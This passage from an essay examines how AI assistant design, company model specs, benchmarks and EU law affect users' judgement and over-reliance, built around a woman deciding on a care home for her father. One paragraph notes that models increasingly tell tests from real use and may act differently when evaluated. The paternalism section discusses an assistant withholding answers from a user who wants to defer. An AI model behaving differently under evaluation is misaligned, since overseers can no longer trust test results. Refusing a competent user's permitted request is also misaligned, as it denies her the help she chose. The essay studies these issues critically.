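Assistants also ask users what they want, and these questions can make people less careful. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing an apartment or a smart lock. For half of them, the assistant asked two questions about their preferences before recommending an option. These people were more satisfied and felt that the assistant understood them better, but they spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing its response, compared with 81 seconds for the others.

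People who had answered questions accepted 76% of the correct responses unchanged, compared with 61% among people who hadn't. They also accepted 52% of the responses that broke one of their stated requirements, compared with 39%. The two groups were therefore almost equally good at telling correct responses from faulty ones, accepting correct ones more often by 24 and 22 points. Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because the responses fitted people's preferences better. But people who had answered questions pointed out only 23% of the mistakes in the parts of the plan that the questions covered, compared with 37% of the mistakes elsewhere. If the assistant asked Ana whether her father would prefer a garden or a larger room, she might be less likely to notice that the home it recommended had no staff at night.

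Questions about the assistant's reasoning seem more promising, but the evidence is weak. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks, some of which contained errors. People asked to identify the assumptions behind a plan accepted fewer faulty drafts than those asked what would happen if a step changed, but not clearly fewer than those who answered no questions. When the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions group was less accurate than the group without questions. Participants found the what-if questions more helpful.

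In *Cognitive Agency Surrender*, Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026) suggest having several AI models disagree openly, with one playing devil's advocate, so that the user has to settle the dispute. They haven't tested this on users. They usefully distinguish the effort of resolving a disagreement from the effort of coping with a slow or cluttered screen, which doesn't help anyone think.

### Showing users how much they hand over

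Feedback on how they use an assistant can show people habits they haven't noticed. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) analysed user-donated data and found that people underestimate how much they rely on language models for subjective personal questions. Someone who thinks she only occasionally asks for a verdict has little reason to change.

The best test so far is the main experiment in *Designing Against Deskilling* (August 2026). It gave 704 people ten fraction problems to practise on, most of them with an assistant. After each problem, some people read a short message about how they had used the assistant, what that meant for their practice, and what to notice next time. The message didn't tell them to use the assistant less.

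People with only the assistant asked for the complete answer on 18% of the problems, compared with 13% for people who also got feedback. Feedback helped to keep people from repeatedly asking for complete answers, though it didn't stop them from asking for a first one. After asking for one complete answer, people without feedback asked for the next one 70% of the time, compared with 56% for people with it. On the unaided test, people with feedback scored about 66% and people without it about 60%.

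This is encouraging, but the margin of error for the test result narrowly includes no effect, and people with feedback did no better than those who practised without AI. The test also came immediately after practice. Feedback didn't make people better at predicting their own scores, so it seems to have changed what they did more than how well they knew their own ability.

The message to Ana might read, "You've asked which option is better three times this week, and you haven't yet said what your father wants." That could prompt her to ring him, but it could also feel like an accusation, especially if she has just spent the afternoon with him. The assistant would also have to examine her conversations for signs of dependence, which would produce false alarms.

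### Displays of uncertainty

An assistant can warn users that it makes mistakes, or mark the parts of an answer most likely to be wrong, so that they check where it is needed. These features often change how users feel more than what they do. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), warnings about the risks of using language models for health information lowered people's trust in the models but barely changed their confidence in deciding when to use one (3.85 out of 5 with warnings, 3.97 without).

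Some ways of displaying an AI's uncertainty make things worse. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with the AI more often, without making them better at spotting its errors. A single rating for the whole answer made people less confident in their own final answers. Marking uncertain relationships within the answer also lowered their confidence and led them to open fewer links and do fewer web searches, apparently because they treated the markings as a substitute for checking.

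The disclaimer that Bo and colleagues tested worked better than either of their more elaborate changes and added almost no time. They warn that people may learn to ignore a message that appears under every answer, which their experiment was too short to detect. A disclaimer also failed to protect people who wrote with a biased assistant.

Making an assistant's answers easier to check is probably better than stating how uncertain they are. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies in which explanations reduced people's reliance on wrong answers only when checking took less effort than solving the problem. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes research in which explanations made people more likely to follow both right and wrong answers, while sources they could verify helped them reject wrong ones. Ana could check a claim about her father's falls in seconds if it linked to her own note. If the assistant's advice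 that he should move were labelled "70% sure", the label would give her nothing to check, and it isn't clear what the 70% would mean.

### Rewards and immediate feedback

Shaw and Nave paid people for right answers and told them immediately whether they were right. This combination produced the largest rise in discrimination of any feature here. People had a reason to check the assistant's answers, and they soon found out when it was wrong.

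Rewarding people for using less help seems much less effective. *Designing Against Deskilling* also gave some people 10 points for a correct answer reached alone or with guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the complete answer. The points had no cash value. People asked for help on fewer problems, but it wasn't clear that they asked for fewer complete answers, and they did no better on the test. The reward encouraged them to avoid the assistant without helping them see when they needed it.

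The main limitation of immediate feedback is that someone has to know the right answer. That is possible with practice cases for social workers, but not with Ana's decision about her father.

### What users will put up with

People often dislike the features that help them most. In the meal experiment, when the AI was wrong, people did worst with the designs they preferred and trusted most. Bo and colleagues found that all three of their changes made people rate the advice as less helpful, and that highlighting also made it seem less accurate.

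In these experiments, the researchers paid the participants and gave them no way to switch such features off, so the results can't show how many people would do so at home. In *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, the psychologist Giuseppe Riva says that professionals in fields such as healthcare and law may accept friction, but that consumers typically abandon systems that demand mental effort, even when the effort would improve their decisions. Ana is a consumer, but her decision is as serious as many that professionals make. She might accept one question about her father but would probably stop using an assistant that questioned her about every sum.

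Buçinca and colleagues therefore suggest using friction only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision. A designer would have to identify those cases in advance, and which part of the decision the user is handing over is a reasonable guide to them.

### Features for Ana's five uses

| Use | Feature | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Notes on falls and medicines | No friction, but every summary links to the entries behind it | She can quickly see what a summary left out |
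| Total of the costs | None | She can check it with a calculator |
| List of considerations | She and her father name theirs before the assistant adds any | The list shapes everything she weighs later |
| Recommendation | She ranks the considerations first, and then the assistant argues against her ranking | The ranking depends on her values and her father's |
| Draft message | She supplies the reasons, and the assistant marks any that it adds | Her brother will take the reasons as hers |

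Nobody has tested a ranking like this on a family decision. The council experiment is the closest evidence, and it supports both halves of the design, since people who began alone developed more arguments of their own and the chatbot later helped them see the other side. The second half matters because people can become attached to their first ranking. Ana has been frightened about falls since the spring, so she may put safety first and then defend that choice. If the assistant's job is to make the best case for her father's kitchen, she at least has to answer that case.

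The assistant should also keep its estimate of the risk of another fall separate from its view of how much that risk matters. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of data analysis in which people found it easier to check and steer an AI's work when the AI set out its subgoals and assumptions in a form they could edit. Ana could then correct the estimate by mentioning the blood-pressure tablet, without arguing with the whole recommendation.

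The right feature also depends on what the user wants. *Designing Against Deskilling* points out that someone filling in a tax return usually just wants it done, so a complete answer gives her what she wants. If Ana has visited two homes, likes both and wants the assistant to pick one, it should pick one. A trainee social worker with the same question would learn more from hints and from hearing afterwards how an experienced colleague decided. The assistant could ask, "Do you want me to choose, or do you want help choosing?" It should ask before it gives a recommendation, because afterwards Ana may no longer be able to say what she would have thought without it.

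### People who need the assistant most

Friction could do the most harm to people who use assistants because they have a disability, are working in a second language, or have no time. For someone who finds typing painful, having to write three sentences before every answer is a barrier. The research offers little guidance on these users. Zheng and colleagues and *Designing Against Deskilling* recruited only people whose first language was English, while Zhi and colleagues and Bo and colleagues required fluency. We therefore can't tell from their results how much the same features would hinder someone who struggles with English.

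The objection is a good reason to separate help with access from help with judgement. An assistant should add no friction when it reads a contract aloud, translates it or corrects someone's grammar. If Ana's father has poor eyesight and asks an assistant to read him the care home's brochure, it should just read it. When the assistant does ask for his view, he should be able to answer by speaking a few words in any language, or by choosing which of four considerations matters most to him. People with disabilities have as much interest as anyone in making their own decisions, and perhaps more experience of others deciding for them, so the assistant shouldn't remove every question for their sake.

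Lack of time is harder to design around. The 10-minute results suggest that people under time pressure should get help immediately. If a hospital wants to discharge Ana's father this afternoon, the assistant should summarise the options at once and perhaps ask which parts of the decision can wait until tomorrow. Every user should also have a button to skip the question without having to explain a disability or an emergency, even though some people will press it out of habit.

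### When the assistant is plainly better

The other objection is that friction wastes effort when the assistant is better than the user. The meal experiment supports this. The AI was right about the ingredient 75% of the time. People who could see its suggestions were right about 57% of the time, with or without friction, so they would have done better by copying the AI's suggestions.

The same figures give a rough estimate of how accurate an AI has to be before the hurdles stop helping. When the AI was wrong, the hurdles raised the share of right answers by 19 points, from 8% to 27%. When it was right, they lowered that share by about 5 points. If people behaved the same way with a better AI, the gains and losses would balance when it was right about 79% of the time (19 ÷ 24). Above that, the hurdles would take extra time and make people's answers less accurate. The figure is very uncertain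 because it depends on small differences in one experiment. But many assistants are far more than 79% accurate at routine tasks, and asking Ana to estimate a column of fees before seeing the total would waste her time.

Friction can still be worthwhile with an excellent assistant in two cases. First, a social worker who has to catch the assistant's rare mistakes needs to keep her skill, so her employer might have her answer before seeing the assistant's answer on one case in ten, and treat the lost time as training. Second, being plainly better at predicting falls doesn't make an assistant better at deciding what Ana owes her father. If she spends ten minutes ranking the considerations and then agrees with the recommendation, the time was still useful because she can now explain her reasons to her brother.

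## Set norms for developers and organisations

Ana can decide to think before she asks, but if she asks first, she can't control what the assistant does. Its developer controls that, and when a social worker uses an assistant at work, her employer controls some of it too. Protective features help only if someone builds them and leaves them switched on.

### Five norms

An assistant should adapt its help to whether the user wants to learn, make a decision or just finish a task, because a complete answer can deprive a learner of practice. But people seldom say which they want, and an assistant that guesses makes one more judgement for them. Asking makes sense only when the user's reply would change the help substantially.

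The assistant should also show where information ends and a verdict begins. "He has fallen three times since the spring" is information, and "he should move" is a verdict. Ana needs to see that point because the weighing starts there. Critics could fairly reply that there is no clear line between the two. The list of four considerations contained no verdict but still favoured the care home, so labelling it "information" might make it look more neutral than it was. The assistant can at least state the priorities behind an explicit recommendation ("this puts his safety above his wish to stay") and say whose views a list leaves out.

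Users should be able to check the reasons an assistant gives. A fluent explanation may only persuade the user, and the reasons in it may not be the ones that produced the answer. Assistants should therefore provide evidence, such as links to Ana's own notes, more than explanation. Checking can't do much to settle the part of a recommendation that depends on values. Ana can only argue with that part, and the assistant has to state it for her to do so.

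Suppose Ana told an agent in March to renew her father's prescriptions every month. If the doctor later stops his blood-pressure tablet, her instruction is out of date, and she may have forgotten giving it. She should be able to cancel a standing delegation easily, and the agent should periodically check whether she still wants it. But people click through cookie notices without reading them, and if Ana did the same with a monthly "still happy with this?", her inattention could be mistaken for consent. A reminder prompted by a change, such as a new entry in the notes about dizziness, would come less often and give her a specific reason to review the instruction. Cancelling doesn't undo what the agent has already done, so it should also ask before any step that Ana can't reverse.

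Developers should test whether users catch planted wrong answers, and what users can do after the assistant is taken away. User satisfaction is no substitute for these tests, because people often like an assistant best when they have stopped checking it. A three-month removal test may finish after the developer has replaced the model. But much of what the test measures depends on the assistant's design, such as whether it answers at once or asks for the user's view first, and a design can outlast several models. A developer could run the long test on each major design and a short test with wrong answers on each new model. Both tests should use volunteers and invented cases.

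Whether employees can use their own judgement depends mostly on the time and authority their employer gives them. A social worker with five minutes per family can't check the assistant's assessment, however clearly it marks its verdicts. She will also soon learn to agree with the assistant if her manager questions her every time she disagrees with it but never when she agrees.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

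OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. The version of 29 October 2026 makes human agency one of five central values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this value as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

The rule on learning is close to the norm above. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (日本時事新聞, 2026), when a request conflicts with a skill the user wants to acquire, the model should briefly explain the trade-off and let her choose between having the work done and doing it together. It should not turn a request for help into an unwanted lecture.

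In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who once asked the model not to let her order sweet things on impulse now asks for a lava cake. Ordering it straight away ignores her earlier request, while refusing outright gives that request too much weight. The model should ask whether she is making a deliberate exception or would like to wait a little before deciding. Ana could use the same arrangement. If she had told the assistant in the spring, "don't let me settle anything about Dad late at night", it could remind her at midnight, and she could still overrule it.

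In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. That seems right here, because a tired woman who has given no earlier instruction and wants a verdict is a much harder case than the cake. The passages he quotes tell the model to consider how the user might respond to overlooked consequences or a chance to think, and to raise these "when appropriate". They also warn against a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants, "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". The passages describe the problem accurately but leave the model to solve most of it.

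OpenAI's approach to standing delegations is more definite. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) explains that the model should not treat a one-off request as a lasting preference unless the user says so. It gives the example of an agent that pays bills automatically but asks again if the payee's bank details change. The agent asks because the facts have changed, as it should with the prescriptions. The model should also distinguish what a user has said from what it has inferred. On the booking form, that distinction would have stopped the agent from treating Ana's wish for a trial stay as her father's agreement.

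These rules vary in strength. OpenAI wants as many as possible to be "guidelines", the weakest of five levels, because context alone can override them. 日本時事新聞 reports that the aim is to give users the most discretion and avoid overprotecting them. Constantin (2026) adds in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that developers who build on the models can also change most of the defaults. So a care-home comparison site might be able to switch off a prompt that would have helped Ana, and she would have no reason to suspect it.

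In *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, Anthropic says it wants Claude to encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude, and to respect people's right to reach conclusions by their own reasoning. It considers reliance acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it. Reliance is less acceptable if the person has said they want to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that the dependence isn't good for them. Anthropic also wants people's trust in AI to depend on whether the AI deserves it, which is roughly what discrimination measures.

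Anthropic's test of endorsement on reflection covers more than OpenAI's rule about skills, because it applies to people who never mentioned a wish to learn. But it has the same weakness as hierarchical accounts of autonomy, since the Ana whom the assistant praised every evening would sincerely endorse her reliance. In practice, when she asks, Claude has to predict what she would endorse, so OpenAI's warning against treating a prediction of a user's decision as the decision itself is a useful limit on the test. The constitution covers only Anthropic's mainline models for general use, and some of the company's specialised models don't fully fit it.

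Both documents direct a model's behaviour. A company could train a model to follow either one perfectly and still not know whether its users reject wrong advice, so published rules cannot replace tests on people.

### Testing whether models support agency

OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. When it scored them against an earlier version, the later GPT-5 models clustered in the mid-to-high 80s for overall compliance. The overall score combines honesty, safety and the quality of the work, so it can't show how a model responds to someone about to hand over a decision.

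*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests this more directly, through six behaviours: asking clarifying questions, avoiding manipulation of the user's values, correcting misinformation, leaving important decisions to the user, encouraging learning, and maintaining social boundaries. Language models simulate the users' requests, check that the requests are suitable and grade the assistants' replies, so the test is cheap to repeat and easy to adapt.

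The assistants tested in the benchmark gave low to moderate support for agency, with large differences between developers and between behaviours. Anthropic's models gave the most support overall but the least on avoiding value manipulation. An average would hide that weakness, and for Ana it could matter more than the other five scores. An assistant might leave the decision about her father entirely to her while steadily changing how much she cares about his safety. Support did not consistently improve as models became more capable or better at following instructions, so developers can't rely on those improvements to increase it. The ranking dates from September 2025, and developers have since replaced the models it ranked.

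A benchmark like this has two limits that newer models won't remove. It grades what the assistant writes, not what the person does next, and a reply that encourages people to think for themselves may have no effect on someone who skips to the last line. It can also penalise an assistant for making a choice that Ana deliberately delegated, because handing the choice back looks supportive even though it is unhelpful.

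Models may also behave differently when they are being tested. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. The report is concerned with dangerous capabilities, but a model that recognised an agency test could also hold back its verdicts during the test. Comparing benchmark scores with records of ordinary conversations would help reveal such differences.

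### Automation bias in European law

Companies can change their own rules at any time, but the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes part of the same concern a legal duty. Article 14 requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output. The Act emphasises this for systems that supply information or recommendations for human decisions.

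The duty was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts. The listed uses include assessing, for a public authority, whether people qualify for essential benefits and services. A system that advised a social worker on a family's funding would therefore probably count as high-risk, but Ana's use of a general assistant at home would not.

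An exemption in Article 6 draws a questionable line. A system on the list can avoid the high-risk category if it doesn't materially influence the decision, for instance because it only does preparatory work and doesn't profile people. The summary that left out her father's tablet might have settled the question for a social worker who read nothing else, even though summarising a file sounds like preparatory work.

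Requiring awareness is also a weak safeguard, because people can know all about automation bias and still accept a wrong assessment. A provider might argue that an on-screen warning and a training slide are enough to meet the requirement. Follow rates on practice cases would be much better evidence that staff can use their power to override. Regulators should be careful about setting a target for overrides, because staff could meet it by rejecting good advice. The organisations using these systems are responsible for part of the remedy, since Article 26 requires them to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

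Lawmakers also have to make decisions with little evidence. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma", because early rules can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting leaves people exposed to harm. If a law required a pause before every recommendation, users could easily end up clicking past it as they do with cookie notices. Lawmakers could instead require providers to measure reliance and publish the results, which would produce some of the missing evidence.

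### A letter without a decision

Article 14 concerns what an overseer must be able to do. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Full Court of the Federal Court of Australia considered whether anyone had made a decision.

Mr Pintarich owed tax and had asked the tax office to waive the interest. In December 2014 he received a letter agreeing to accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, which it described as including interest. He paid on time. The tax office later told him the letter was a mistake and it had not waived the interest. An official had entered some details into a template for bulk letters, and the computer had generated the rest. The official hadn't checked the wording before the letter went out.

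Two of the three judges sided with the tax office. They held that a decision ordinarily requires both a conclusion that someone has reached through a mental process and some outward expression of it. The letter expressed a conclusion about the interest that no official had reached, so there was no decision for Mr Pintarich to rely on.

Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision must change as governments automate their work, and that people need to be able to rely on what an authority sends them. His objection is powerful because the majority's rule allows an authority to benefit from its own failure to think. It could hold citizens to the letters it likes and disown the others. The majority thought such unusual facts unlikely to arise often, which looks less reassuring now that software can write a different letter for every recipient. Legislation can close the gap,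 for example by treating a decision made by an approved computer program as the responsible official's own, as Australia's social security law does.

The majority's test closely resembles Hieronymi's idea of settling a question, and it works well for Ana's booking agent. The statement on the form that her father agreed to come was, in the court's terms, an outward expression with no conclusion behind it.

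The test is less useful for the recommendation. A social worker who glances at an assistant's assessment and clicks "approve" three seconds later has probably reached a conclusion through a mental process, even if she thought very little. The judges didn't have to say how much thinking a decision requires, because the official hadn't thought about the interest at all. Their test can therefore identify what Shaw and Nave call autopilot, but it would miss most cognitive surrender.

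Copying the court's remedy would also be a mistake. If an employer could say that a refusal of funding was "not really a decision" because the social worker hadn't thought about it, the family would have been denied proper consideration and would also be unable to hold the employer responsible for the refusal. An organisation that sends out an assistant's output should answer for it as its own, and should separately have to show that somebody considered the case.

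### Whether a developer may resist the wish to defer

Suppose the assistant asks Ana for her view and she types, "I'm exhausted, just tell me." She is a competent adult, and choosing to delegate can be an exercise of autonomy. A developer that makes the assistant withhold its answer is interfering with her choice for what the developer believes is her own good, which is the usual meaning of paternalism.

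An argument in OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* supports Ana. It says that OpenAI values human autonomy and intellectual freedom, and that training models to choose which instructions to obey according to OpenAI's own view of what is good for society would mean judging morality on a very broad scale. A company that refused to let people defer to its assistant would similarly be judging how they ought to live. But a company whose assistant readily tells millions of families what they owe their parents is also judging morality on a broad scale. Respect for autonomy is a good reason both to comply with Ana's request and to show her whose ranking the answer uses.

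How the assistant resists matters. In *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill imagines a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, someone may seize him and turn him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the danger is not certain and he knows about it, he may cross if he likes. Philosophers such as Joel Feinberg call stopping him to make sure he knows the danger "soft" paternalism, because it only ensures that the choice is his own. Asking Ana one question is soft paternalism. Refusing to answer until she has written three paragraphs, or pretending to have no view, would be hard paternalism.

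The move also affects Ana's father. The case against paternalism protects people's choices about their own lives, but Ana is making a choice about his. If the assistant asks her, "What does he say about it?", it is looking after his interests, much as a solicitor might by insisting on seeing him alone. The objection to paternalism is stronger if he is the one asking the assistant. At 82, he has as much right as anyone to let an assistant choose between two homes for him, and it would be insulting for the assistant to doubt him because of his age.

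Someone has to choose whether an assistant gives an immediate verdict or asks a question by default. Leaving that choice to users isn't neutral, because most people never open the settings. Users should have the final say for decisions about their own lives, and the best time to set a preference is before they need advice late at night. For a social worker, the employer should choose, because her mistakes can harm a family and she shouldn't be able to switch off checks just because they are tedious. Regulators also have better grounds for setting minimum requirements for such work than for private conversations.

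Developers have the information to choose a sensible default for everyone else, but they also have an interest in the result. Their incentives are mixed. A verdict can end a conversation quickly while a series of questions prolongs it, and a subscriber who pays a flat fee costs the company more the more she asks. But the company gains when Ana comes back, so it may find it convenient to respect her wishes when she wants to rely on the assistant more. Anthropic addresses this conflict by saying that it wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is. Unlike a friend, however, a company has shareholders, and Ana can't see how it measures success internally.

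Developers could make such promises easier to believe by not rewarding product teams for the number of decisions people bring to the assistant, and by letting outsiders run the reliance tests. They could also publish the default, the reason for it, and how often users followed the assistant's advice before and after they changed it.

None of this gives the assistant grounds to keep arguing with Ana. If it has asked once and she still wants an answer, it should give one. It can say that the answer puts safety first, that it has seen nothing from her father about the move, and that a trial stay would leave the decision open.
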